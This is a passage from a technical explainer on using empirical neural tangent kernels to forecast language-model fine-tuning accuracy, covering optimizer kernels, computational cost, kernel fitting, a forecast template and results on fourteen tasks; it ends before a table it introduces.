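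The kernels nevertheless performed similarly. On six tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, the LoRA kernel's score was at most 4 points below the full kernel's. The largest drop was on RTE, a small textual entailment task, where accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.2%. One likely reason for the similarity is that each layer has its own random matrix, so errors from different layers partly cancel.

The result applies to plain gradient descent, whereas the original LoRA experiments focused on Adam. It also describes only the start of training, because A begins to receive gradients once B is nonzero. If LoRA adapts only some of the weight matrices, the comparison should use a kernel restricted to those matrices.

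### The optimizer

For plain gradient descent, the one-step derivation extends directly to batches. The gradient of a batch is the sum of its examples' gradients, so a step changes the output on x by

−η Σᵢ χᵢ K(x,xᵢ)

This change is linear in χ for any number of classes, so the same kernel works for any batch size.

Adam is harder to imitate. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step each average contains a single gradient, so the result is just the gradient's sign. Early in training, with a small learning rate, the gradients have not changed much, and Malladi and colleagues therefore approximate Adam by SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount η. For one training example x', a step is

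θ₁ = θ₀ − η sign(χ) sign(∇f(x';θ₀))

and substituting it into the linearized model gives

f(x;θ₁) − f(x;θ₀) ≈ −η sign(χ) ⟨∇f(x;θ₀), sign ∇f(x';θ₀)⟩

The inner product on the right is the asymmetric SignGD kernel. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for x and (1, −2) for x'. A step that raises the output on x' moves the weights by η(1, −1), which raises the output on x by 2η. A step that raises the output on x moves the weights by η(1, 1), which lowers the output on x' by η. Swapping the two examples can therefore change the sign of the kernel. The ordinary kernel for this pair is 1 in either order.

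Ordinary kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel. The symmetric substitute, ⟨sign ∇f(x), sign ∇f(x')⟩, uses the signs of both gradients. It equals the number of weights on which the signs agree minus the number on which they disagree, which is 0 for the pair above. This kernel discards the sizes of both gradients, so it no longer matches the SignGD step exactly, but standard solvers can handle it.

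The two sign kernels perform about equally well on most tasks. The exception is TREC, in which the model sorts questions into six types. With 64 examples per class, the asymmetric kernel got 21.0% and the symmetric one 82.0%, compared with 92.6% for fine-tuning with Adam. The kernel gap was therefore about 72 points with one kernel and about 11 with the other, although both are reasonable choices for the same optimizer. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the asymmetric kernel scored poorly because it requires a non-standard solver.

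Some evidence suggests that SignGD is a fair stand-in for Adam. In the same study, fine-tuning with SignGD reached accuracy similar to Adam's, and sometimes higher (85.4% compared with 79.6% on TREC with 16 examples per class). But similar final accuracy doesn't show that the two optimizers take the same path.

A more basic problem appears when a batch contains more than one example, because the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs. If both examples from above are in one batch, each with χ = −1, their combined gradient is (4, −1) and the step goes in the direction (1, −1). If the model then nearly fits x', and the χ for x' shrinks to −0.1, the combined gradient is (3.1, 0.8) and the step goes in the direction (1, 1). The second weight now moves in the opposite direction although neither example's gradient features have changed, so no fixed table of pairwise similarities can reproduce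 the reversal.

*Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit* (Littwin and Yang, 2023) proves the general version, that in the infinite-width limit where features stay fixed, the change in output under an adaptive optimizer depends nonlinearly on the loss derivative. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023), a longer treatment, covers Adam with its full gradient history and shows that the sign kernel is exact for SignGD when the batch size is 1 but generally not for larger batches. Malladi and colleagues take this to mean that no kernel can describe general Adam training with large batches. Yang and Littwin still use the term "kernel", but for a nonlinear one. Because the network still learns no features in this limit, a departure from the sign kernel is not evidence of feature learning.

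Small batches have this problem too. Malladi and colleagues ran Adam with batches of 2, 4 or 8, so their sign kernels were approximate from the first step. Tasks with three or more classes cause the same difficulty even for a single example, because the loss gradient is then a weighted sum of several logits' gradients, whose weights change during training.

One way around this is to make Adam's scaling independent of the current batch. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) replaces Adam's running average of squared gradients with its expected value, which leads to a kernel that includes momentum and adaptive step sizes. For a pretrained model, the analogous kernel would divide each weight's term in the ordinary inner product by a fixed estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. This kernel would be symmetric and work for any batch size, but its accuracy would depend on the quality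 of the estimate.

A forecaster who controls the fine-tuning run can take the simpler option of using plain gradient descent, whose kernel needs no approximation for the optimizer. In the prompt-based experiments, gradient descent's accuracy was within 4 points of Adam's.

### The examples and the cost

Malladi and colleagues drew five training sets for each task and size because a few dozen examples can easily be unrepresentative. They limited each test set to 1,000 examples to save time.

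The kernel takes little storage. A six-class task with 64 examples per class has 384 training examples, so the kernel has 2,304 rows, one for each pair of example and class. Its roughly 5.3 million entries take 21 MB in 32-bit numbers. The gradients take far more space, because each row needs its own. For a model with 125 million parameters, each gradient takes 0.5 GB and the total is about 1.15 TB. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each takes 28 GB and the total is about 65 TB. Test gradients add less to the storage, because one can discard each after computing its inner products with the training gradients.

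The arithmetic is less of an obstacle than the storage. For the smaller model, comparing every pair of rows takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a processor that does 10¹³ a second would finish in roughly a minute. Most methods for making the kernel easier to compute therefore aim to avoid storing the gradients. The table shows how much gradient storage each method would need for this task.

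| Method | 125 million parameters | 7 billion parameters | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every gradient | 1.15 TB | 65 TB | Storage |
| Jacobian-vector products | 0.5 GB | 28 GB | About 885,000 extra forward computations |
| Summed logits | 0.19 TB | 11 TB | Differences between classes |
| Random projection to 4,096 numbers | 38 MB | 38 MB | Noise, which can hide faint features |

Another option is to use fewer examples. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed kernels on 32 examples, which is too few to measure how the fit improves with more data.

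### Exact methods

*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) compares ways to compute the kernel exactly. One of them uses Jacobian-vector products. A backward pass on x' gives the gradient of one output with respect to the weights. A modified forward pass on x then computes how fast each output changes as the weights move in the direction of that gradient, and these rates are the kernel entries. This method only has to keep one gradient in memory at a time.

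In exchange, the method requires more computation. The six-class example needs 2,304 backward passes, and each gradient then requires a forward computation on all 384 examples. Novak and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small numbers of examples and models with many outputs. It also works for the asymmetric sign kernel, since one can take signs between the backward and the forward pass, but not for the symmetric sign kernel, which needs the signs of both gradients. Malladi and colleagues report that the symmetric kernel took substantially more memory and time. Storing only the signs would reduce the memory needed, since two bits per weight are enough to record positive, negative or zero.

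The other method, structured derivatives, uses the same factorization as the LoRA result. For a single input vector, the gradient for a weight matrix is an outer product of two vectors, u and g, so one can store these instead of the whole matrix. Novak and colleagues found that this method was often the only way to compute the full kernel for image classifiers with 1,000 classes.

The savings are smaller for text because the network applies the same matrix to every token (a word or piece of a word), and each token has its own u and g. The gradient for a 768×768 matrix has 589,824 entries. Storing u and g for every token takes a third as many numbers for a text of 128 tokens, and the same number for a text of 384 tokens.

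### Approximations and what they lose

Mohamadi and colleagues replace the C logits with their sum divided by √C. For the ten-class image task CIFAR-10, this reduces the kernel's size from 1.8 TB to 18 GB. They prove that, at random initialization, the relative error shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Intuitively, a sum of C independent Gaussian output vectors, divided by √C, has the same distribution as any one of them. Wei and colleagues used a similar shortcut for their image kernels, differentiating only one logit.

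That argument doesn't apply to pretrained label words. The gradient of the summed logits for "great" and "terrible" gives the direction that makes both words more likely, but the task depends entirely on the difference between their logits. The sum and the difference would behave alike if the output vectors were random, but pretraining has given these two words related vectors. For two classes, using the difference is safer and takes the same amount of computation. With more classes, the summed kernel omits all the interactions between them.

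Mohamadi and colleagues also tested the approximation on trained networks. The approximate and exact kernels grew further apart during training, but their predictions became almost identical, which surprised the researchers. This may be because a trained network already fits its training labels, leaving little for either kernel to correct. That explanation would not apply to fine-tuning on a new task, whose labels the network has not yet fit. The approximate kernel was also usually more accurate than the exact one. This is a problem for forecasting, because the extra accuracy makes the kernel gap look too small.

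This use of random projection comes from research on data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a model's prediction. *TRAK* (2023), a data attribution method, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to perhaps a thousand numbers. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) describes the previous step as linearizing the model around its trained weights, so the shortened vectors are compressed gradient features in the sense used here. Their inner products approximate the kernel. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) explains that later calculations can then use a small matrix whose size depends on the projection and not on the number of model parameters.

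The matrix that projects a gradient over 300 million weights down to 1,024 numbers would take over 1 TB to store, so *TRAK* generates it in blocks. Projection also doesn't always save arithmetic. In the six-class example, projecting every gradient to 4,096 numbers with a dense matrix takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, nearly twice as many as computing the exact kernel.

The typical error of a projected inner product is about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths, where k is the number of dimensions kept. With k = 4,096, that is 1.6% of the product. Because the error scales with the total length of the gradients, it can hide a task-relevant variable whose own gradients are tiny. The fit would then be poor even though the exact kernel contains the variable. Projection also limits the kernel's rank to at most k. With k = 1,024, a kernel of 2,304 rows must be singular, and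 a fit without a ridge can no longer match arbitrary training labels. For this task, k should be well above 2,304.

One can also compute the kernel from a subset of layers. This kernel is exact for a run that freezes the other layers, but for full fine-tuning it omits the contribution of their gradients. The extreme case is a linear classifier on the last layer, which had about twice the error rate of the full kernel in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. A poor fit from a few layers might therefore mean only that the useful gradients were in the omitted layers.

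Any of these approximations can make a fit look poor when the exact kernel would do well. A sensible check before drawing conclusions from a low score is to compute the exact kernel on a few dozen examples with Jacobian-vector products, and compare its entries and predictions with those of the approximate kernel.

### Choosing an output for text generation

The theory of Malladi and colleagues covers models that generate text one token at a time, but their experiments use only a masked model on classification tasks. A generative model assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary at each position, and no short list of label words narrows these down, so an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 5 million outputs. The full kernel is impractical to compute, so one has to choose a smaller output that still captures what fine-tuning is meant to change.

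If the answers are short and fixed, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters of a multiple-choice question, the logits of the first answer token are enough, and the task becomes ordinary classification.

For longer answers, the obvious candidate is the log-probability of a reference answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training usually maximizes this quantity, so the inner product of two such gradients measures how much a step on one answer raises the log-probability of another. The drawback is the same as with probabilities in classification. At each position, the gradient is

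∇z_y − Σᵥ pᵥ ∇zᵥ

where z_y is the logit of the correct token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, with each token v weighted by its current probability pᵥ. As the probabilities change, so does this gradient, even if the gradients of all the logits stay fixed. A kernel built from log-probabilities can therefore change during training that is perfectly lazy.

Comparing two answers can avoid the sum over the vocabulary. If the answers differ only in their final token, the sum cancels, and the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between two logits. If they diverge earlier, the later tokens follow different text, so the sums cancel only partially. Comparing answers makes most sense when the forecast concerns a choice between two behaviors, such as complying with a request or refusing it.

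Summing over tokens tends to give long answers larger gradients and more influence on the fit, while averaging gives answers more equal influence. The kernel should use the same convention as the training loss. Training usually conditions each token on the preceding part of the reference answer, but at test time the model conditions on what it has generated so far, so a fit that works well on reference text may do worse on generated text.

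A kernel over reference answers can rank given candidates but can't generate new text by itself. To generate text, one can use the linearized model. The fitted coefficients αᵢ define a weight change, Δθ = Σᵢ αᵢ∇f(xᵢ;θ₀), and adding ⟨∇zᵥ(x;θ₀), Δθ⟩ to each pretrained logit zᵥ(x;θ₀) gives the linearized prediction for the next token. One Jacobian-vector product computes this correction for the entire vocabulary, so one can sample whole answers from the linearized model and grade them the same way as the fine-tuned model's.

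## Fitting the kernel and issuing a forecast before training

Once the kernel has been computed, fitting a task with it takes little computation, but the score depends on several choices. Forecasting from that score is harder because calculating the kernel gap requires the accuracy of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

### The fit, step by step

This procedure follows Malladi and colleagues, who used the same training examples for the kernel and for fine-tuning, with a separate validation set the same size as the training set.

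1. Add the pretrained model's output to the kernel's. A prompted model is already useful (RoBERTa-base scored 79.0% on SST-2 before any fine-tuning), so the kernel only has to correct its errors.
2. Scale the labels to match the logits. Suppose the label for a positive review is 1, and the pretrained model already scores "great" 4 points above "terrible". Squared loss would count this as an error of 3 and pull a correct answer down. Multiplying the labels by a scale s avoids the problem. Malladi and colleagues tried scales of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and infinity, where infinity means leaving out the pretrained output.
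3. Treat each class logit as a separate output. An example then has one target per class, s for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the prediction is the class with the largest output. With two classes, the difference between the logits gets the targets s and −s.
4. Choose the scale and the ridge on the validation set. The ridges they tried were 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which makes 25 combinations with the five scales.
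5. Score the chosen fit on test examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

The last step matters because few-shot validation sets are tiny. With two classes and 16 examples per class, each validation example changes accuracy by about 3 points, so the best of 25 settings usually owes its score somewhat to chance. The search for fine-tuning was even wider. For plain gradient descent, Malladi and colleagues tried 15 combinations of batch size and learning rate and checked each run at eight points, which gives 120 candidates. Part of a measured gap could come from this wider search, and fixing the learning rate in advance removes most of that advantage.

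For squared loss, this is the earlier kernel regression formula with a ridge λ and scaled labels:

f̂(x) = f(x;θ₀) + K(x,X) (K(X,X) + λI)⁻¹ (sy − f(X;θ₀))

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version that leaves out both the pretrained output and the ridge, so the fit depends only on the kernel and the labels.

The logistic version replaces squared loss with the loss that classifiers normally use. With labels of +1 and −1, it looks for coefficients αᵢ that minimize

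Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢf̂(xᵢ))) + (λ/2) αᵀKα

where f̂(x) = f(x;θ₀) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x,xᵢ). At the minimum αᵢ = −χᵢ/λ, where χᵢ is the derivative of the loss at the fitted output. Examples that the fit classifies confidently get almost no weight, and there is no penalty for being too confident in a correct answer. Since χᵢ itself depends on the coefficients, one has to solve for them iteratively. Malladi and colleagues justify the label scale by reference to squared loss, but they report training the coefficients of their symmetric kernels on a regularized logistic loss. Anyone who repeats the fit should record which loss they used, because the two can give quite different answers.

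### An example with two reviews

Suppose the training set has one positive review, x₁, and one negative review, x₂. The output is the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible", and the pretrained model gives both reviews a score of 1, so it gets the negative one wrong. Each review has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with the other. With s = 2, the targets are 2 and −2, and the errors to correct are 1 and −3. With a ridge of 1, the coefficients solve

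3α₁ + α₂ = 1 and α₁ + 3α₂ = −3

which gives α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = −1.25.

Now take a new review with a pretrained score of 0.5 and kernel values of 0.4 with x₁ and 1.2 with x₂. The fit predicts

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 1.2 × (−1.25) = −0.7

so it classifies the review as negative, because the review resembles x₂ more than x₁.

For a general label scale s, the prediction is 0.1 − 0.4s, where 0.1 is what remains of the pretrained model's output and −0.4s comes from the labels. If s were below 0.25, the review would be classified as positive. As s grows, the 0.1 becomes negligible next to the label term, so using an infinite scale amounts to leaving out the pretrained output.

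The logistic version with the same kernel and ridge gives coefficients of about 0.270 and −0.545, and a prediction of about −0.05. It misclassifies the negative training review, giving it a score of 0.18. In this example, a ridge of 1 regularizes much more strongly under logistic loss than under squared loss, so the ridge needs to be tuned separately for each loss.

### Why the gap cannot be the forecast

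The kernel gap is fine-tuned accuracy minus kernel-fit accuracy. Before training, a forecaster has only the kernel-fit accuracy and so can't compute the gap. Once the fine-tuned model exists, one can inspect its features directly, but the gap is still useful for interpreting a finished run or building a record of past tasks.

That term alone can be misleading. With 16 examples per class, Malladi and colleagues' kernel scored similarly on RTE, the small entailment task (60.0%), and TREC, the question-sorting task (56.0%). Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent also reached 60.0% on RTE, but it reached 80.3% on TREC, about 24 points above the kernel.

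### Signals available before training

Held-out kernel accuracy is the simplest signal, but a low value could mean that the task is impossible. In a two-class task with random labels, the kernel and fine-tuning would both score about 50%, and there would be no feature to learn. Label noise is a milder version of the same problem. Randomly flipping a fraction p of the test labels in a two-class task changes a model's expected score from a to p + (1 − 2p)a. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that is right 95% of the time scores only 77%, and a true gap of 10 points between the kernel and fine-tuning shrinks to 6.

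A forecaster can use the kernel fit to look for bad labels before training. Wang and colleagues used it to estimate how much each training example helps or hurts test accuracy. They computed the kernel once, refitted it on many subsets of the training data, and averaged the changes in accuracy as they added each example. They then flipped 10% of the labels and inspected the examples in order, starting with the most harmful. This found the flipped labels faster than the other methods they tried in seven of eight experiments, and about as fast in the eighth. However, a correctly labeled example could also look harmful if its label depends on a missing feature, since the label contradicts what the kernel predicts from the other examples. Somebody has to read the suspicious examples to see which ones are actually mislabeled.

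The kernel's improvement over the pretrained model accounts for the starting point, unlike absolute accuracy, but it isn't much better at identifying gaps between the kernel and fine-tuning. The kernel improved by 7.0 points on CR (customer reviews), 6.9 on RTE and 8.0 on SNLI, yet the gaps were 0.1, 0 and 7.9 points. On TREC it improved by 28.6 points and still fell far short of fine-tuning. A small improvement might mean that the pretrained model is already close to the best possible score, or that there are too few examples to learn from.

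Unexplained training error is of little use by itself, because it is generally zero without a ridge and otherwise depends on the ridge's size. In the two-review example, the fit leaves errors of 0.75 and −1.25, or about 21% of the original squared error. A better measure is the leave-one-out error, which is the error on each training example when the fit uses only the others. For squared loss, it can be computed without refitting, as αᵢ divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹. The two reviews have leave-one-out errors of 2 and −3.33, both larger in magnitude than the pretrained model's errors of 1 and −3. Each review makes the prediction for the other worse, which the training error does not show. High leave-one-out error can come from contradictory labels, an oversized ridge, or a training set in which no two examples have much in common.

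Alignment between the labels and the kernel's leading eigenvectors helps explain where the error comes from. An eigenvector of the kernel matrix is a pattern of scores across the training examples, and its eigenvalue measures how easily the kernel can fit that pattern. With eigenvalue μ and ridge λ, the fit leaves a fraction λ/(μ + λ) of the pattern unexplained. The two-review kernel has one pattern that raises both scores together (eigenvalue 3) and one that moves them apart (eigenvalue 1). The first pattern accounts for 20% of the squared error to be corrected and the second for 80%, so most of the error lies along the pattern the kernel fits less easily.

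Poor alignment could come from a faint feature, but random labels also produce it. Random labels spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, so the top 10 of 100 capture about 10% of them on average. Shuffling the real labels and recomputing the alignment gives a baseline without recomputing the kernel. If the real labels align no better than shuffled ones, the alignment gives no evidence of a useful feature, possibly because there isn't one. The leading eigenvectors may also reflect something irrelevant that strongly affects the gradients, such as text length.

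The last signal is the size of χ, the loss derivative, at the pretrained weights, which can be computed without a kernel. A large χ gives the gradients more opportunity to change, but χ measures confidence, so even an accurate model can have a large one. If a model gave every correct answer a probability of 51%, it would have perfect accuracy and a χ of 0.49, close to the averages that Malladi and colleagues measured on several of their tasks. Badly chosen label words can also make χ large.

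None of these signals was designed to predict a gap, and some were designed to predict fine-tuned accuracy itself. *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (2021) derives a score for image models from the correlation between labels and gradients, then uses it to rank pretrained models without fine-tuning any of them. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues predict performance from properties of the kernel such as its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. If such scores work well, a bad score means that fine-tuning will probably do badly too. The scores are then useful for choosing a model, but a bad score is weak evidence that fine-tuning will learn new features.

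### Estimating the missing accuracy

To predict a gap, a forecaster needs an independent reason to expect fine-tuning to succeed, which results on past tasks can provide. The simplest approach is to fit a line to those results, giving an expected fine-tuned accuracy of a + b × kernel accuracy. The expected gap is then a + (b − 1) × kernel accuracy. A lower kernel score predicts a larger gap only if b is less than 1, which the forecaster has to establish from data on the same model and similar tasks.

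A richer estimate can use properties of the dataset and the training settings. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trained a predictor of the final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using more than 1,300 LoRA fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run had a different combination of dataset and settings. The predictor used 14 static features, such as dataset size and the share of near-duplicates, and 10 features from the first 100 steps of training, such as how steadily the loss fell.

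On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error was 3.50 points with static features alone, 3.38 with early-training features alone, and 1.47 with both. A method that used the accuracy of smaller models on the same data had an error of 2.11. That method may be the better option for a forecaster because it doesn't involve the model being forecast.

Even the static error of 3.5 points is large compared with most kernel gaps. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments with gradient descent and 16 examples per class, ten of the fourteen gaps were smaller than 4 points. The static estimate could detect a gap as large as TREC's but not one as small as QNLI's (2.0 points).

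The error would probably also be larger on a new task, because every run in the main experiment used the same base model and test, and only the training data and settings varied. The combined predictor had an error of 5.02 points on Llama-3-8B, where it was fitted to 400 runs, and 3.75 points on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. Each predictor was fitted to runs of the same model it was tested on, so these figures don't show how well a predictor would transfer between models.

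Another problem is that a predictor trained on past runs reflects what usually happens, while the most interesting runs are those where fine-tuning does something unusual. If new features are rare and lead to unexpectedly high accuracy, the predictor will tend to underestimate accuracy on the tasks where they form.

### What a partial run can add

How much of the outcome can anyone know before the first step? Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, address this question in general terms. They treat the final score as random, because runs with the same settings still differ in their random seeds and in the order of the data. A predictor has static information about the model and dataset, plus whatever it has observed in the first c steps of training. The smallest possible expected squared error then splits into two parts:

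L(c) = L_int + V_opt(c)

L_int is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the entire run. V_opt(c) is the extra uncertainty from having watched only the first c steps, and it can only fall as c increases. Under certain assumptions about the later part of training, the paper argues that it falls no faster than a power law, Kc^(−α), where K is a constant, not the kernel. Tasks with a larger α become predictable after fewer steps.

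The tasks fall into three groups. For sentiment classification tasks such as SST-2, static information was nearly enough to predict the outcome, and a partial run added little. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, early training often had long plateaus, and predictions were unreliable until much of the run was complete. For tasks with very noisy labels, the outcome remained hard to predict no matter how much of the run was observed.

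The experiments used five language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and 1,500 runs for each combination of task and number of steps. Luo and colleagues also tested how early they could classify a task. The classification after 25 steps matched the one from the full data on 69% of tasks. After 100 steps it matched on 90%, and doubling the length of the partial run did not change this.

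These results are limited evidence about forecasting. Luo and colleagues assigned tasks to the three groups using curves fitted to the results, so the 90% measures how quickly the classification settles rather than how well anyone predicted it. They also measured uncertainty by the variation between runs, which they acknowledge is not the same as prediction error. If all 1,500 runs ended at 62%, the variation would be zero, but a forecaster who had expected 50% would still be wrong by 12 percentage points.

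The contrast between SST-2 and GSM8K is still suggestive, because the toy network with tiny starting weights also goes through a long plateau and then improves rapidly as it amplifies a faint feature. If real networks behave similarly, static estimates of fine-tuned accuracy will be least reliable on the tasks where features change the most. Nobody has tested this connection directly, and plateaus can have other causes.

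A forecast based on a 100-step partial run is also no longer made before training, since some features may have started to change by then. A reasonable compromise is to issue one forecast before the first step and another after 100 steps, and to score them separately.

### A forecast template

A forecast has to be specific enough that two people who disagree about it beforehand would agree afterward on whether it was correct. The example uses SNLI because the kernel accuracy is already available. The expected accuracy, the probability and the thresholds are illustrative.

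| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and task | RoBERTa-base on SNLI: does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? |
| Prompt | First sentence, question mark, blank, comma, second sentence. Label words: "Yes", "Maybe", "No" |
| Data size | 64 training and 64 validation examples per class, 1,000 test examples, five random draws |
| Optimizer | Plain gradient descent on all weights, batch size 4, 6,144 steps, final weights used |
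| Learning rate | 0.001, with no search |
| Kernel fit | Ordinary eNTK of the three logits, logistic loss, ridge and label scale chosen on the validation set |
| Accuracy before training | Pretrained model 49.8%, kernel fit 65.5% |
| Expected fine-tuned accuracy | 75%, with a typical error of 5 points |
| Named internal change | The model comes to represent and use whether the two sentences mention different numbers of people |
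| Probability | 17% |
| Checking rule | A linear classifier on the model's activations detects the difference with under 60% accuracy before fine-tuning and over 80% after. Removing the direction it uses lowers the model's accuracy on such pairs by at least 10 points more than removing a random direction. Both must hold in three of the five draws. |
| Void if | The classifier already reaches 60% on the pretrained model, or fine-tuning fails to beat the pretrained model's accuracy |

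The named change differs from the label so that the classifier can't succeed just by reading off the model's answer. For the same reason, every pair in the check should be a contradiction, half because of the number of people and half for some other reason. You can check the first condition under "void" before issuing the forecast, because it concerns only the pretrained model.

The 17% is the probability that this particular feature forms. The expected gap is 75 − 65.5 = 9.5 points. The first number has an error of 5 points, and the second has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Assuming these errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability of a gap above 5 points is about 81%. The chance that the feature forms is a guess, 20% if the gap is above 5 points and 5% if it isn't. The total probability is 0.81 × 0.20 + 0.19 × 0.05 ≈ 0.17.

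Malladi and colleagues reached 77.3% by fine-tuning on this task with a searched learning rate, so a large gap would not be surprising. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the named feature would form, which they didn't test. Reducing the error in expected accuracy from 5 points to 3.5 would change the final probability only from 17% to 18%. Increasing the chance of the feature given a gap from 20% to 50% would change it from 17% to 41%. Records of which features formed in past runs would therefore help a forecaster more than a better prediction of accuracy.

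## What the kernel predicted on fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues posted their study of fourteen language tasks in 2022 and presented it at ICML in 2023. They used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a current model, so the results are best read as a historical record of how one small model behaved. They are still the most useful data a forecaster has, because the study compared the kernel fit with fine-tuning and measured how closely training followed the kernel.

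### Tasks and training

Eight of the fourteen tasks involve a single piece of text. Four of these are about reviews. In SST-2, MR and CR the classes are positive and negative, and SST-5 has five grades. MPQA is about the opinion expressed by a short phrase. The other three are Subj (subjectivity), TREC (question types) and AG News (four news topics).

The other six tasks involve pairs of texts. MNLI and SNLI are three-way entailment tasks, and RTE is a two-way version. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP it does this for two questions.

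For each task, Malladi and colleagues drew five training samples with 16 examples per class and five with 64, and added some runs with 512. They used the handwritten prompts and label words from Gao and colleagues, and fine-tuned with both plain gradient descent and Adam. Training ran longer on tasks with more examples and classes, from 1,024 steps for a two-class task with 16 examples per class to 12,288 steps for TREC with 64. Scores are accuracies, except on MRPC and QQP, where they are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

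### The thresholds

The definition of kernel behavior contains no numbers, so Malladi and colleagues chose three thresholds by hand and applied them to each training sample:

- Solved: the kernel fit reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned score.
- Linearization: the linearized model recovers at least half of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model.
- Fixed features: the kernel distance, which is the average relative change in the kernel's entries, is below 2.0.

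A sample counts as showing kernel behavior only if it passes all three. They report that the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks and that 8 of those showed kernel behavior: SST-2, SST-5, MR, CR, Subj, RTE, MRPC and QQP.

They chose the thresholds for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers, which is good advice. The 90% rule is lenient when the pretrained model is already good. On CR, the pretrained model scores 86.2%, which is 91% of the fine-tuned score, so it would pass with no fitting. The rule is also easier to pass on two-class tasks. If fine-tuning reaches 60%, the kernel needs only 54%, which is barely above guessing with two classes but well above it with three. The test for a "fixed" kernel is loose too, because a kernel distance just under 2.0 means that the average entry has changed by almost twice its original size.

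### Kernel fit against fine-tuning

The table gives average scores with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent. The last column is the gap for standard fine-tuning, without a prompt.

| Task | Pretrained | Kernel fit | Fine-tuned | Gap | Gap without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 46.0 | 45.8 | −0.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 71.9 | 86.4 | 85.6 | −0.8 | 9.8 |
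| CR | 86.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 0.6 | 10.1 |
| MPQA | 68.2 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Subj | 54.6 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TREC | 27.4 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| AG News | 68.7 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| RTE | 53.1 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| MRPC (F1) | – | 79.2 | 82.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
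| QQP (F1) | – | 66.4 | 69.2 | 2.8 | 16.4 |

With a prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning is under 3 points on eight tasks and over 5 points on four: TREC, SNLI, MNLI and QNLI. The same four tasks have the largest gaps between Adam and the symmetric sign kernel. On SST-5 and MR the kernel did slightly better than fine-tuning, though by less than the variation between samples. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the kernel can beat fine-tuning on small training sets because its coefficients can give unusual examples less weight.

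The count of 12 solved tasks is somewhat high. Three tasks have averages below the 90% line in the table: TREC (83%), SNLI (85%) and MNLI (88%). The paper also reports that the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning on 10 tasks, and it lists MPQA as a failure in one caption.

The size of the gap also depends on how much there was to learn. Fine-tuning improved the TREC score by 65.8 points, and the kernel recovered 77% of that improvement, even though the gap was largest on TREC. It recovered only 60% on MNLI and 57% on SNLI. By this measure, these two entailment tasks are the clearest failures, and TREC is about level with MPQA (78%) and QNLI (75%).

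Going from 16 to 64 examples per class narrowed the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning on some tasks and widened it on others. The gap fell from 24.3 to 15.4 points on TREC and from 6.9 to 3.6 on MPQA. On three entailment tasks, fine-tuning improved more with the extra examples than the kernel did, so the gap grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points on SNLI, from 6.2 to 8.3 on MNLI and from 2.0 to 5.5 on QNLI.

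For a forecaster, the important question is whether a low kernel score goes with a large gap. In this table it hardly does. The best straight line through the fourteen tasks is

fine-tuned score ≈ 10.5 + 0.91 × kernel score

so a kernel score that is 10 points lower goes with a gap that is only 0.9 points larger. The kernel score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the gap. SST-5 is a large part of the reason, since the kernel scored just 46.0% on it and fine-tuning did no better. Without SST-5, a score 10 points lower goes with a gap 2.3 points larger, and the kernel score accounts for about 29% of the variation. A result that changes this much when one task is removed isn't a sound basis for a forecast.

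### Did fine-tuning follow the linearized model?

Similar scores don't show that fine-tuning followed the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also evaluated the linearized model at the weights where fine-tuning ended. The kernel fit chooses its own change in the weights, whereas this test uses the change that fine-tuning actually made. If the linear approximation is accurate, the result should perform about as well as the fine-tuned model. The test needs a finished run, so it can't be part of a forecast, but it can help explain a gap afterward. These are the results on eight of the tasks with Adam and 64 examples per class:

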